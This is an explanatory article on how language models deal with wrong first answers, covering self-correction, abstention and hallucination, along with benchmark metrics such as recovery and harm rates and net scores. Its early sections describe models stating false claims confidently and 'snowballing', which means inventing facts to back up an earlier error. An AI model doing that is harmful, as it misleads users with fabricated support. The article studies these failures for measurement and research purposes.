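# How language models recover from their own first-pass errors: correction, abstention and hallucination

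## What can happen to a wrong first answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use them to answer questions. Many of the answers are right, but the wrong ones often sound just as fluent and assured. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or unsupported claim that a model states as fact.

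A model's first-pass answer is the one it reaches before any check or revision. If that answer is wrong, the model may then correct it, replace it with "I don't know", repeat it, or add further false claims that build on it. The outcome determines whether the user gets a true answer, a false one or none.

### How a model writes, and why an early mistake stays

Models read and write text in units called tokens, typically a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. A sampling procedure picks one, and the chosen token joins the text. The model then runs again on the slightly longer text, as *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) explains in its introduction to the subject. In symbols, the probability of an output y₁, …, y_T in reply to a prompt x is

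P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

At each step, the model predicts the next token from everything to the right of the bar. From the second token onwards, this includes its own earlier output, and the formula does not account for whether that output is true.

Suppose the lighthouse in the fictional town of Harle opened in 1874, and a user asks a model when it opened. The model has written "The Harle lighthouse opened in 18" and gives the token "74" a probability of 45% and "47" a probability of 40%. Sampling happens to pick "47". Every later token then depends on a text in which the lighthouse opened in 1847. If the next sentence names the architect, the most likely name is now somebody who was designing lighthouses in the 1840s.

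The model cannot go back and delete the "47". *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the main structural weakness of the whole method, since an early local error can spread through everything that follows. What the model can do is write more, for instance "in 1847. No, that is wrong, it was 1874." The error and the correction then sit side by side in the text, and later tokens depend on both. (Diffusion language models, a less common design, work differently. They fill in many positions at once and can change tokens already in place, and *Targeted Remasking* (2026) proposes that they first swap a suspect token for a neutral placeholder so that it stops misleading the predictions around it.)

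*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for how early errors make later ones more likely. Let q be the chance that a step fails when all the steps before it are right, and let c measure how strongly earlier failures raise the chance of a later one. The chance of failure at step t is then about q(1 + c)^(t−1). For example, if q were 1% and c were 0.1, the chance of failure would be 1% at the first step and about 6% at the twentieth. The paper presents the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to any model.

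*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the stronger claim, made by some critics, that compounding errors doom any long output. It argues that later tokens routinely revise earlier ones, and that grammar and nearby words leave little room for error in most tokens, so the risk is concentrated in a small number of key tokens. In the lighthouse sentence, "47" is a key token, while "in" is not. On this view, an early mistake influences what comes next but doesn't determine it, so the same wrong date can lead to quite different endings.

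### Five outcomes

The best outcome is a correction. After arriving at 1847, the model might recall that Harle had no harbour before 1860, reject that date, and give 1874. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the general pattern as a first answer, then feedback on it, then a revision. The feedback can come from an outside source, such as a search engine, or from the model's own assessment of its answer. Intrinsic self-correction is when the model revises its answer without new evidence, tools or outside feedback. Revision can also introduce an error, since a model that started with 1874 could change its answer to 1847.

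The model may instead withdraw the date and write "I don't know when the Harle lighthouse opened." This keeps the user from believing the wrong date but doesn't tell them when the lighthouse opened. Abstaining is the right move here only because 1847 was wrong. If the model had first answered 1874, the correct date, abstaining would have withheld it from the user.

The model may also repeat its wrong answer. If it has wrongly said that a lighthouse opened in 1847, it sometimes leaves the date uncorrected, and sometimes appears to check the date and then confirms it. The user may well find the answer more convincing after the apparent check, even though the model has consulted nothing new.

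Elaboration is worse, at least in the number of false claims. The model writes that the lighthouse opened in 1847, after the wreck of the brig Adela, and that Thomas Orme designed it. The wreck and the architect are both invented, but they fit the date and make it look better supported. Producing further false claims to support an earlier error is known as snowballing.

Finally, the model may give 1847 without any sign of doubt and admit the mistake only after the user says the date seems too early. Acknowledging that an answer already given is wrong is called a retraction. A retraction does not guarantee a correction, since the model may then give 1874, 1868 or no date. It also depends on the user having some reason to doubt the answer, and most people who ask when a lighthouse opened don't already know.

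These outcomes can follow one another in a single conversation. A model can elaborate on 1847 for three paragraphs and then retract all of it, or retract only the date and keep what it said about Thomas Orme.

### Where the first pass happens, and who can see it

A model's first-pass answer can appear in its hidden reasoning, in the response on the screen, or in an earlier turn of the conversation, so users can't always inspect it.

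Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, this reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The model generates it one token at a time, like any other text, so a wrong date in the reasoning also becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. But if the model writes 1847 in its reasoning and then corrects it to 1874, the user receives only "1874" and doesn't learn of the error.

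OpenAI does not show developers its models' raw reasoning, and provides a summary only on request. Anthropic returns at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, and many Claude models omit even that by default. An app built on either service can therefore show its users no more than a summary, which can easily omit a date that the model considered and dropped. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for others to run, and anyone who runs such a model can read its reasoning in full.

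In the visible answer, by contrast, the user sees the first pass and whatever follows it, so a later correction helps only those who read that far. Reasoning and answer are also not always cleanly separated, because some of OpenAI's models can write visible text before their reasoning and between stretches of it. A wrong date may then already be on the screen when the model starts checking.

The user can also see an earlier turn by scrolling up. When the user sends a new message, the software normally passes the conversation so far back to the model, so "1847" becomes part of the input. Whether the old hidden reasoning is included depends on the model. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 receive the earlier messages without the reasoning, unless a developer arranges otherwise, whereas GPT-5.6 models by default also receive whatever earlier reasoning is available. Suppose the model had wavered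 between 1847 and 1874 in its reasoning before settling on 1847, the wrong one. If the user objected, an older model would have only its unhedged answer to read, while a newer one would also have the record of its wavering. This may not help, since the reasoning may also contain the bad argument that led to 1847.

### "I don't know", "I won't" and "I think"

Researchers use the word abstention broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as the refusal to answer a query and traces it to the question, the model's knowledge or human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) adopts the same division and gives an example of each. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that name. A model cannot know who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie* because the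 novel does not exist. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock calls for a refusal for safety reasons.

Abstention here means declining to answer because the model does not know or is unsure. It excludes refusals on safety grounds. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two using pairs of nearly identical requests. If a user asks how to find the phone number of a person who does not exist, the model should decline because there is no number to find. If the person is a real private individual, it should decline because someone might misuse the number. The two kinds of refusal may be hard to tell apart by wording alone, since "I can't help with that" could answer both requests, but only the first is about avoiding a factual error.

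A request for clarification is a separate outcome, in which the model postpones its answer and asks the user for missing information. If Harle had an old lighthouse and a new one, a model that knew both dates could sensibly reply, "Which of them do you mean?"

Hedged errors are the hardest to classify. "I think it opened in 1847" gives a wrong date, but the wording warns the user that it may be wrong. Wen and colleagues place abstention on a scale from a full answer to a full refusal, with replies that decline and then guess anyway in the middle. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reserves the word "hallucination" for errors delivered with confidence, which excludes suitably hedged ones, and treats hedging as a third option besides answering and abstaining. The hedge must, however, reflect how uncertain the model is about that particular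 answer. If a model puts "I think" in front of everything, its users can't tell the wrong date from the dates it has right.

These boundaries affect what researchers count. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test that poses physics questions about videos, instructs its automated grader to treat a hedged reply as an answer if it commits to something. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) count a request for clarification as an abstention, and count a reply as a plain answer only if it contains no uncertainty or caveats. "I think it opened in 1847" is an answer under the first rule and could well count as an abstention under the second. Abstention figures from different tests therefore do not always measure the same behaviour.

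### Not knowing, and being wrong despite knowing

The example so far does not specify why the model wrote 1847. Perhaps the model guessed because its training text never mentioned the Harle lighthouse, or mentioned it too rarely for the model to learn the date. Or perhaps the model would usually answer 1874 and made a mistake this time.

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate errors a model makes because it lacks the answer from errors it makes despite knowing it. The model answers each question six times, once by taking the most probable token at every step and five times with some randomness. They class the model as knowing the answer if it appears all six times and as ignorant of it if it never appears, and they leave mixed cases aside. They then ask the known questions again in altered settings and look for errors.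 In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly gave the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, then switched to the Arctic fox under a prompt that merely asked for factual and precise answers.

This distinction affects which of the five outcomes are possible. A model that lacks the date gains little from rechecking its own answer, so it needs an outside source or should abstain. If the model has the date, a different prompt may be enough to recover it without new information. A user who sees only "1847" can't tell whether the model has the date.

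Nor does the model's certainty settle the question. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, treat knowledge and certainty as separate matters, which gives four kinds of wrong answer:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the correct answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the correct answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Certainty here is a score that researchers compute, most simply from the probability the model gave to the answer's tokens. The model's wording may not reflect this score, so it can state 1847 flatly even when its certainty is low. The top left cell is the most troubling for any method that relies on low certainty to trigger a check, because the correct date is available but nothing prompts the model to look for it.

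A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration alone does not show which answers are wrong. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

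## How correction, abstention and hallucination are measured

Researchers measure correction by comparing a model's answers to the same question before and after revision. Each answer can be right or wrong, which gives four possible transitions: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to wrong. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted these transitions for 29 open-weight models that had to reconsider their answers without new evidence.

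### Recovery, harm and the break-even point

The recovery rate R is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right. The harm rate H is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong.

R = (wrong answers repaired) / (all initially wrong answers)

H = (right answers spoiled) / (all initially right answers)

The denominators differ, so the change in accuracy is not simply R minus H. If A is the initial accuracy, revision can repair answers only among the 1 − A that began wrong, and can spoil them only among the A that began right. Hence

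change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH

Take Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems in arithmetic. Revision kept 186 right answers, spoiled 44, repaired 381 and left 708 wrong. So A = 230/1,319 = 17.4%, R = 381/1,089 = 35.0% and H = 44/230 = 19.1%. The repairs added 28.89 percentage points and the harm took away 3.34, for a gain of 25.55. Accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, even though the model spoiled almost one in five of its right answers. (An initial accuracy of 17% is very low for this model on school arithmetic, and the test set-up probably explains much of it. The figures serve better as a worked example than as a forecast for ordinary use.)

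Revision breaks even when the repairs and the harm cancel, that is, when (1 − A)R = AH. Solving for A gives

break-even accuracy = R / (R + H)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the break-even accuracy is 0.350 / (0.350 + 0.191), or about 65%. A model with these rates gains accuracy by revising if it starts below that level and loses accuracy if it starts above it. One that started at 90% would lose nearly 14 points.

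Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model in the same family, shows how this can hurt a strong model. On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages, it kept 2,762 right answers, changed 159 from right to wrong, corrected 122 wrong answers and left 227 wrong. Its recovery rate was again 35.0% and its harm rate was 5.4%, which puts the break-even point at an initial accuracy of about 87%. The model started above that, at 89%. Because it began with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones, it lost 37 right answers overall, or 1.1 points. Olmo-3.1-32B, another open-weight model, corrected just 20.7% of its errors on the same questions but still gained 1.7 points, because it changed only 1.4% of its right answers to wrong ones.

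A recovery rate on its own is especially hard to interpret for yes/no questions, where changing a wrong answer always corrects it. A model that reversed 35% of its answers at random would have a recovery rate and a harm rate of 35% each, and revising would raise its accuracy only if it had started below 50%.

The break-even point has a second meaning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, showed that accuracy converges on it if a model revises again and again, provided R and H stay the same from round to round. Writing A* for the break-even accuracy and A₀ for the initial accuracy, accuracy after t rounds is

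A_t = A* − (1 − R − H)^t × (A* − A₀)

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, this formula would give an accuracy of 43% after one round, 55% after two and 60% after three, and never more than 65%. Yang and colleagues write it using two quantities from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), the "confidence level" (1 − H) and the "critique score" (R). Their formula closely matched five rounds of revision by eight models, all now old. Constant rates are still a strong assumption, because models tend to fix the easiest errors in the first round and R may well fall after that.

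Published figures also differ in their denominators. The 44 right answers that Llama-3.1-8B changed to wrong ones are 19.1% of its initially right answers but 3.3% of all the questions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports transitions as shares of the whole test set, so its highest figure for right answers turned wrong, 13.25% on a pair of hard benchmarks, is lower than the harm rate, which is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. If initial accuracy were 40%, for example, the harm rate would be 33%.

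Recovery rates are also hard to compare between models because each model has its own set of errors to repair. *AhaPro* (2026), a test built from rebus puzzles, defines a model's first answer as the first candidate that the model explicitly prefers in its reasoning and then examines. By that definition, Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers and Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected 20 of 203. Both models got the first answer wrong on only 68 puzzles. Of these, Max corrected 4 and Plus corrected 10, which is too few for a firm ranking.

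### Counting errors when a model may decline

The four transitions do not include "I don't know" as an answer. Suppose a model faces *N* questions, gives *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *p* partly correct ones, and abstains on *a* questions. The table below defines the usual measures and applies them to two models tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and the other figures are calculated from these.

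| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 24% | 22% |
| Overall error rate | i / N | 75% | 26% |
| Abstention rate | a / N | 1% | 52% |
| Coverage | (N − a) / N | 99% | 48% |
| Error among attempted answers | i / (N − a) | 76% | 54% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | i / (i + p + a) | 99% | 33% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | −51 | −4 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When o4-mini failed to get a question right, it nearly always gave a false answer, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini did so a third of the time and otherwise abstained. Still, more than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini did give were wrong.

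Which model scores higher overall depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, then per hundred questions o4-mini scores 24 − 75k and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26k. So o4-mini scores higher only if k is below about 0.04, or a twenty-fifth of the reward for a right answer. The two-point difference in accuracy doesn't measure the effect of abstaining, because these are different models. We can't tell from the totals how many of the questions gpt-5-thinking-mini declined it would have answered correctly.

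The conditional hallucination rate is easy to misread, because it leaves out everything the model got right. If h is the conditional rate and A the accuracy, then

overall error rate = (1 − A) × h

A model that is right 90% of the time, wrong 9% and abstains on 1% has a conditional rate of 90%, because it gives a wrong answer to nine in ten of the questions it doesn't get right. A model that is right 20% of the time, wrong 20% and abstains on 60% has a conditional rate of only 25%, but gives its users more than twice as many false answers. The conditional rate is useful for studying what a model does when it lacks the answer, but the overall error rate is a better guide to how many false answers reach users.

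### AA-Omniscience and the model that never answers

The net score comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025) built the original version with an automated system that wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The system also rewrote or discarded ambiguous questions. For example, one draft question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the final question specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

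Jackson and colleagues test models without search or other tools. They instruct the models to give only the answer, and to be clear if they don't know it, because that is better than a wrong answer. A separate model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the reference answer to a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without a reliable source, the reply counts as not attempted.

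The net score adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and gives nothing for any other response. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version of the benchmark, 1.1, has 3,000 questions and a new grading model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and its scores are not directly comparable with earlier scores. Most models score lower on this version, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes to the removal of questions that had become too easy.

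A model that replies "I don't know" to everything has an overall error rate and a conditional hallucination rate of zero, the best possible. Its error rate among attempted answers is undefined, because it attempted none. Its net score is also zero, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Only its accuracy and coverage, both zero, show that it is useless.

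In practice, none of the 36 models came close to this, and the one that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions. Artificial Analysis's general ranking of models leaves out the net score and counts accuracy and the conditional hallucination rate separately, giving accuracy twice the weight. A model that never answered would get full marks for the hallucination part and none for accuracy.

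Jackson and colleagues suggest a smaller penalty as a possible remedy, for example half a point per wrong answer. A model would then score 25 instead of zero if it answered everything and got half of it right, which lifts it above the model that never answers. But the penalty also determines when guessing pays. If an answer has probability q of being right and a wrong answer costs k points, answering beats abstaining on average when q − k(1 − q) > 0, or

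q > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of half a point, the threshold falls to 33%, so the scoring would reward some answers that are more likely wrong than right.

### Nine possible outcomes

Adding abstention to the transitions gives a table of nine cells.

| First-pass answer | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Withheld after revision |
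|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept | Spoiled | Right answer lost |
| Wrong | Repaired | Still wrong | Error withdrawn |
| Withheld | Right answer added | Wrong answer added | Still withheld |

With only four cells, any rise in accuracy is an equal fall in errors. With nine, the two changes come apart. As shares of all questions,

change in accuracy = repaired + right answers added − spoiled − right answers lost

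change in overall error rate = spoiled + wrong answers added − repaired − errors withdrawn

Both can therefore fall at once, if the model withdraws many errors and loses many right answers along with them.

Revision studies such as Zhang's usually fill the four cells at the top left. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience report only the totals of the three columns. If a model arrives at 1847 for the Harle lighthouse in its hidden reasoning, has doubts and replies "I don't know", these benchmarks record an abstention, just as they would if it had arrived at 1874, the correct date, or at no date at all. So the 52% of questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined could be any mixture of questions where it withdrew a wrong answer, withdrew a right one or never had one.

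A few studies measure more of the outcomes in the table. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) cover the whole row for wrong first answers. They asked four open-weight models questions without giving them sources and kept the ones each model got wrong. They then asked those questions again under various conditions, usually with the wrong answer replayed in the conversation and often with passages to consult. Of 26,665 attempts, about 27% gave the right answer, 35% repeated the old error, 20% gave a different wrong answer, 17% ended in abstention, and 2% failed or gave no single answer. These shares reflect the mix of conditions, some of which included passages containing the answer, so they do not show how often models recover unaided.

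Pagadala and colleagues also compared replies to the same question and passages with and without the replayed error. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell by 12.6 points. When the model lost a right answer this way, it abstained more often than it repeated the error. A study with four cells would have had to count all these losses as right answers turned wrong, although many were abstentions that gave the user no false claim.

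*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports "withheld" rates for both right and wrong first answers, though only for answers that had survived one repetition of the question. When offered the option to abstain on trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B withheld 94% of its persistent errors and corrected none of them. It also withheld 62% of the answers it had consistently got right. If it had started with 50 answers of each kind, and the answers it did not withhold had stayed the same, it would have been left with 3 wrong answers and 19 right ones. The error rate among attempted answers would have fallen from 50% to 14%, and accuracy across all 100 questions from 50% to 19%.

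The bottom row has been studied least. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tests part of it. When a model answers "Unknown" to a multiple-choice question, a follow-up prompt removes that option and requires the model to choose one of the four original answers. This can show that the model had the right answer when it abstained, but random guessing would also produce the right answer a quarter of the time.

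The "still wrong" cell covers both repeated wrong answers and new ones, as when a model changes its answer from 1847 to 1868 and both dates are wrong. The difference matters because a changed answer at least gives the user a reason to doubt it. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) counts the two separately. In one of its settings, 78.9% of the wrong answers to answerable questions were replaced by new wrong answers.

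None of these studies takes one set of first answers, abstentions included, through a single revision and counts all nine outcomes.

### Partly right answers and long ones

Partly correct answers count as zero in the net score but are included in the denominator of the conditional hallucination rate. Suppose a model gives 400 correct and 300 incorrect answers and abstains on 300 questions. Its conditional rate is 50% and its net score is 10. If a more lenient grader moves 100 of the incorrect answers to "partly correct", the conditional rate drops to 33% and the net score doubles to 20, even though the model's answers have not changed.

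The boundaries between grades are hard to draw consistently. Under the original grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, "100.2 million" is correct if the reference answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partly correct if the reference is "28 million". An answer of "1.5" for software version 1.5.0 is incorrect because it is right but incomplete, which closely resembles the instructions' own definition of a partly correct answer. In another example, the model hedges, saying it does not know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers. This answer is graded "not attempted" even though one of the names is right.

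Long answers are harder still to score, because one reply can contain dozens of claims. If each answer makes 40 claims, and each claim has an independent 99% chance of being true, then on average 1% of claims are false, but about a third of answers contain at least one false claim. Either figure could be called the error rate. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work by Artificial Analysis, gives a document zero if it contains any material hallucination. This strict scoring suits legal briefs, where one invented precedent can ruin the whole document, but it gives the same score to a document with one such error as to a document with ten.

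A revision can also correct three claims in a long answer and make a fourth, previously correct claim wrong, so the answer as a whole doesn't fit in any one cell of the table. Researchers can classify each claim separately instead, but then they need a rule for claims that the revision deletes. A model that deletes a doubtful sentence has in effect abstained on it, but measured coverage falls only if someone has listed what the answer should contain.

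### Grading errors, unreadable answers and prompts

All these measures depend on a person or, more often, a program deciding which answers are right. Tran's main scoring method checks whether the reply contains the reference answer, so it gives credit for "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the right answer is Edward Hopper. Tran also tried a language model as the judge, but it didn't meet the accuracy standard he had set in advance. Pagadala and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as their main judge and had a different model grade gpt-oss-120b's answers, so that no model was the only judge of its own work.

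Even rare grading errors can badly distort the recovery rate of a strong model, because it has so few wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, its revision changes only the wording, and the grader mislabels 2% of answers, independently each time. The grader will record about 116 wrong first answers and about 20 repairs among them. The apparent recovery rate is 17%, although the model has repaired nothing. An equal number of false harms offsets the false repairs, so the measured change in accuracy is still zero and does not reveal the problem.

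Answers that software cannot read can also distort measures of correction. Zhang counts them as wrong, so a model that only fixes its formatting can appear to have corrected itself. In some of Zhang's tests, the model had to reply with either KEEP or CHANGE and a final answer, and the old answer could stand by default if the reply was unclear. OLMo-3-7B got 533 answers right on GSM8K both before and after revision, and revision neither fixed a wrong answer nor spoiled a right one. Of the 1,301 answers it kept, 432 stood only because of this default. Under the same rule, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy went from 37.9% to 37.1%. Scoring its revised answers directly gave 0%, which Zhang treats as a formatting problem rather than a reasoning failure.

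An attempt cut off by a length limit can also look like an error. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers on GSM8K and changed 31 correct ones to wrong, but 650 of its 1,319 first attempts hit the length limit before the reasoning was finished. Some of the 27 corrections may just be second attempts that got further.

The wording of the question matters most for abstention. AA-Omniscience openly invites models to admit ignorance, and Tran's results show that an explicit option to abstain can strongly affect right answers as well as wrong ones. A coverage figure therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and the same model may answer far more often in an app whose instructions never mention uncertainty. Abstention also depends on the material supplied with the question. In the tests by Pagadala and colleagues, Google's Gemma-4-31B abstained in 8.5% of its replies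 when it had no passages to read, and in 57.8% when it had passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. The comparison is not exact, because every reply without passages followed a replayed wrong answer, while some of the replies with passages did not. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano abstained in under 2% of its replies in both cases.

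## Asking a model to check its own answer without new evidence

The simplest way to get a model to correct itself is for a user or program to send back the question and the model's first answer with an instruction such as "Review your answer". The model then writes a final version. This is the basic form of intrinsic self-correction.

The case for asking a model to check its own answer without new evidence rests on three premises: checking an answer is easier than producing one, the model can therefore tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and it then changes only the wrong ones. If all three hold, revision corrects some errors and leaves right answers alone, so accuracy can only rise.

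In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can reach the right answer on its second attempt didn't give it on the first. The first premise is supposed to answer this objection, so it is the place to start.

### Is checking easier than producing?

For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. In Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the task is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. One such formula is (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c). If a model proposes a = true, b = false, c = false, one pass through the clauses shows that the second fails. Changing c to true fixes it. With 20 variables there are over a million possible assignments to search, but checking any one takes only a single pass.

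*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends this idea to reasoning in general. It describes a solution as a path of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion. A model has to find the whole path to generate a solution, but only has to check that each step follows from the last to verify one. This intuition about the task doesn't establish how well any particular model checks the steps.

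*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested self-checking on advanced mathematics. Human annotators marked each step of the solutions that three models had written, and each model then marked its own steps. On all but a few problems, the models agreed with the annotators more often than their steps were correct. That is encouraging, but it is a weak standard, because a model that approved every step would agree with the annotators exactly as often as its steps were correct. If only 30% of the steps were correct, a model that rejected every step would agree 70% of the time.

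The premise that checking an answer is easier than producing one is harder to support for facts. To check that the Harle lighthouse opened in 1847, a model has to recall when it opened, just as it did to answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) observes that work on self-correction tends to assume that models are better at verification than generation, and cites an earlier experiment in which the Qwen-2 model showed no such advantage on a standard set of factual questions. It attributes that result to facts that models have already learned well, and argues that verification does have an advantage for other facts.

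A model can check answers more accurately than it produces them and still lose accuracy by revising. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right. On review, it flags 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones, so 84 of its 100 verdicts are correct. It then replaces all 20 flagged answers, which corrects 5 of the 12 wrong ones and makes all 8 right ones wrong. Accuracy falls from 80% to 77%.

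### Early gains, and the help behind them

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model answers, writes feedback on its answer and uses that feedback to rewrite it, then repeats the last two steps up to four times. The method uses a few worked examples in each prompt and no extra training. Across seven tasks, it improved the output of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 points on average.

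Much of that came from tasks with no single right answer. In dialogue, for instance, judges preferred GPT-4's revised replies 74.6% of the time and its first replies 25.4% of the time. The reported gain of 49 points is the difference between those shares, so it can't be compared with a gain in accuracy.

The loop barely improved accuracy on school arithmetic. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, and the other two models gained 0.2 points each. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Even if it criticized only wrong answers, it approved at least three-quarters of them. This is direct evidence against the second premise, at least for models of that generation. Madaan and colleagues found that the gains rose above 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers for the model.

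Two other early methods, RCI and Reflexion, relied on an answer key. Huang and colleagues pointed out that the software compared each answer with the key and stopped the loop as soon as the two matched. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, so the harm rate was zero by design and accuracy could only rise or stay level. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with and without the answer key.

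| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, the gains with the answer key required little skill. A program that kept GPT-3.5's correct answers and guessed among the untried options for the rest would fix a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the remainder in the second. This would fix half the errors in total and raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

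Without the key, accuracy fell in every row. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept about three-quarters of its first answers through two rounds, and the answers it did change went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. (They tested GPT-4 on samples of only 200 questions, so its smaller losses are less certain than GPT-3.5's.)

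### What makes a test of self-correction fair

An answer key is the most blatant way to flatter self-correction, but there are others. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed work published up to May 2024 and found that researchers often ran together three separate questions:

1. Can a model improve its best possible first answer using only its own abilities?
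2. Can it do so with outside information?
3. Is the final result better than other methods would give?

Each of these questions needs its own kind of experiment. Kamoi and colleagues call a set-up unrealistic if it uses information that nobody would have in practice, such as the correct answer. They call it unfair if the first answer is weaker than it had to be. A system that searches the web only when revising is unfair, since it could have searched the first time. It may still be useful, and it can be tested under the third question, but it doesn't show that the model improved on the best first answer it could have given.

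A weak first prompt has the same effect. One of the *Self-Refine* tasks asked for a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision raised ChatGPT's score from 44 to 67. Huang and colleagues noticed that the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt had. When they moved that information into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after.

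The third question concerns compute. One round of feedback and revision takes three calls to the model, which could instead be used for another method. Self-consistency, for example, has the model answer the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. Huang and colleagues found that this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5% with three answers per question, and to 88.2% with nine. In the table above, one round of self-correction, which also takes three calls, lowered the accuracy of a slightly different version of GPT-3.5 by 0.8 points.

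By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks, except those whose answers split into parts that the model can check one by one. They identified the feedback step as the bottleneck. Their survey predates most of the models now in use, so we can't conclude from it whether current models can correct themselves this way, but its criteria for a fair experiment also apply to newer results.

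### How the request is worded

Huang and colleagues tried three feedback prompts on GPT-4-Turbo, and none produced better answers than the model's first ones. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that the wording was still at fault. One of the prompts told the model to "find problems" with its answer, which suggests that the answer has problems.

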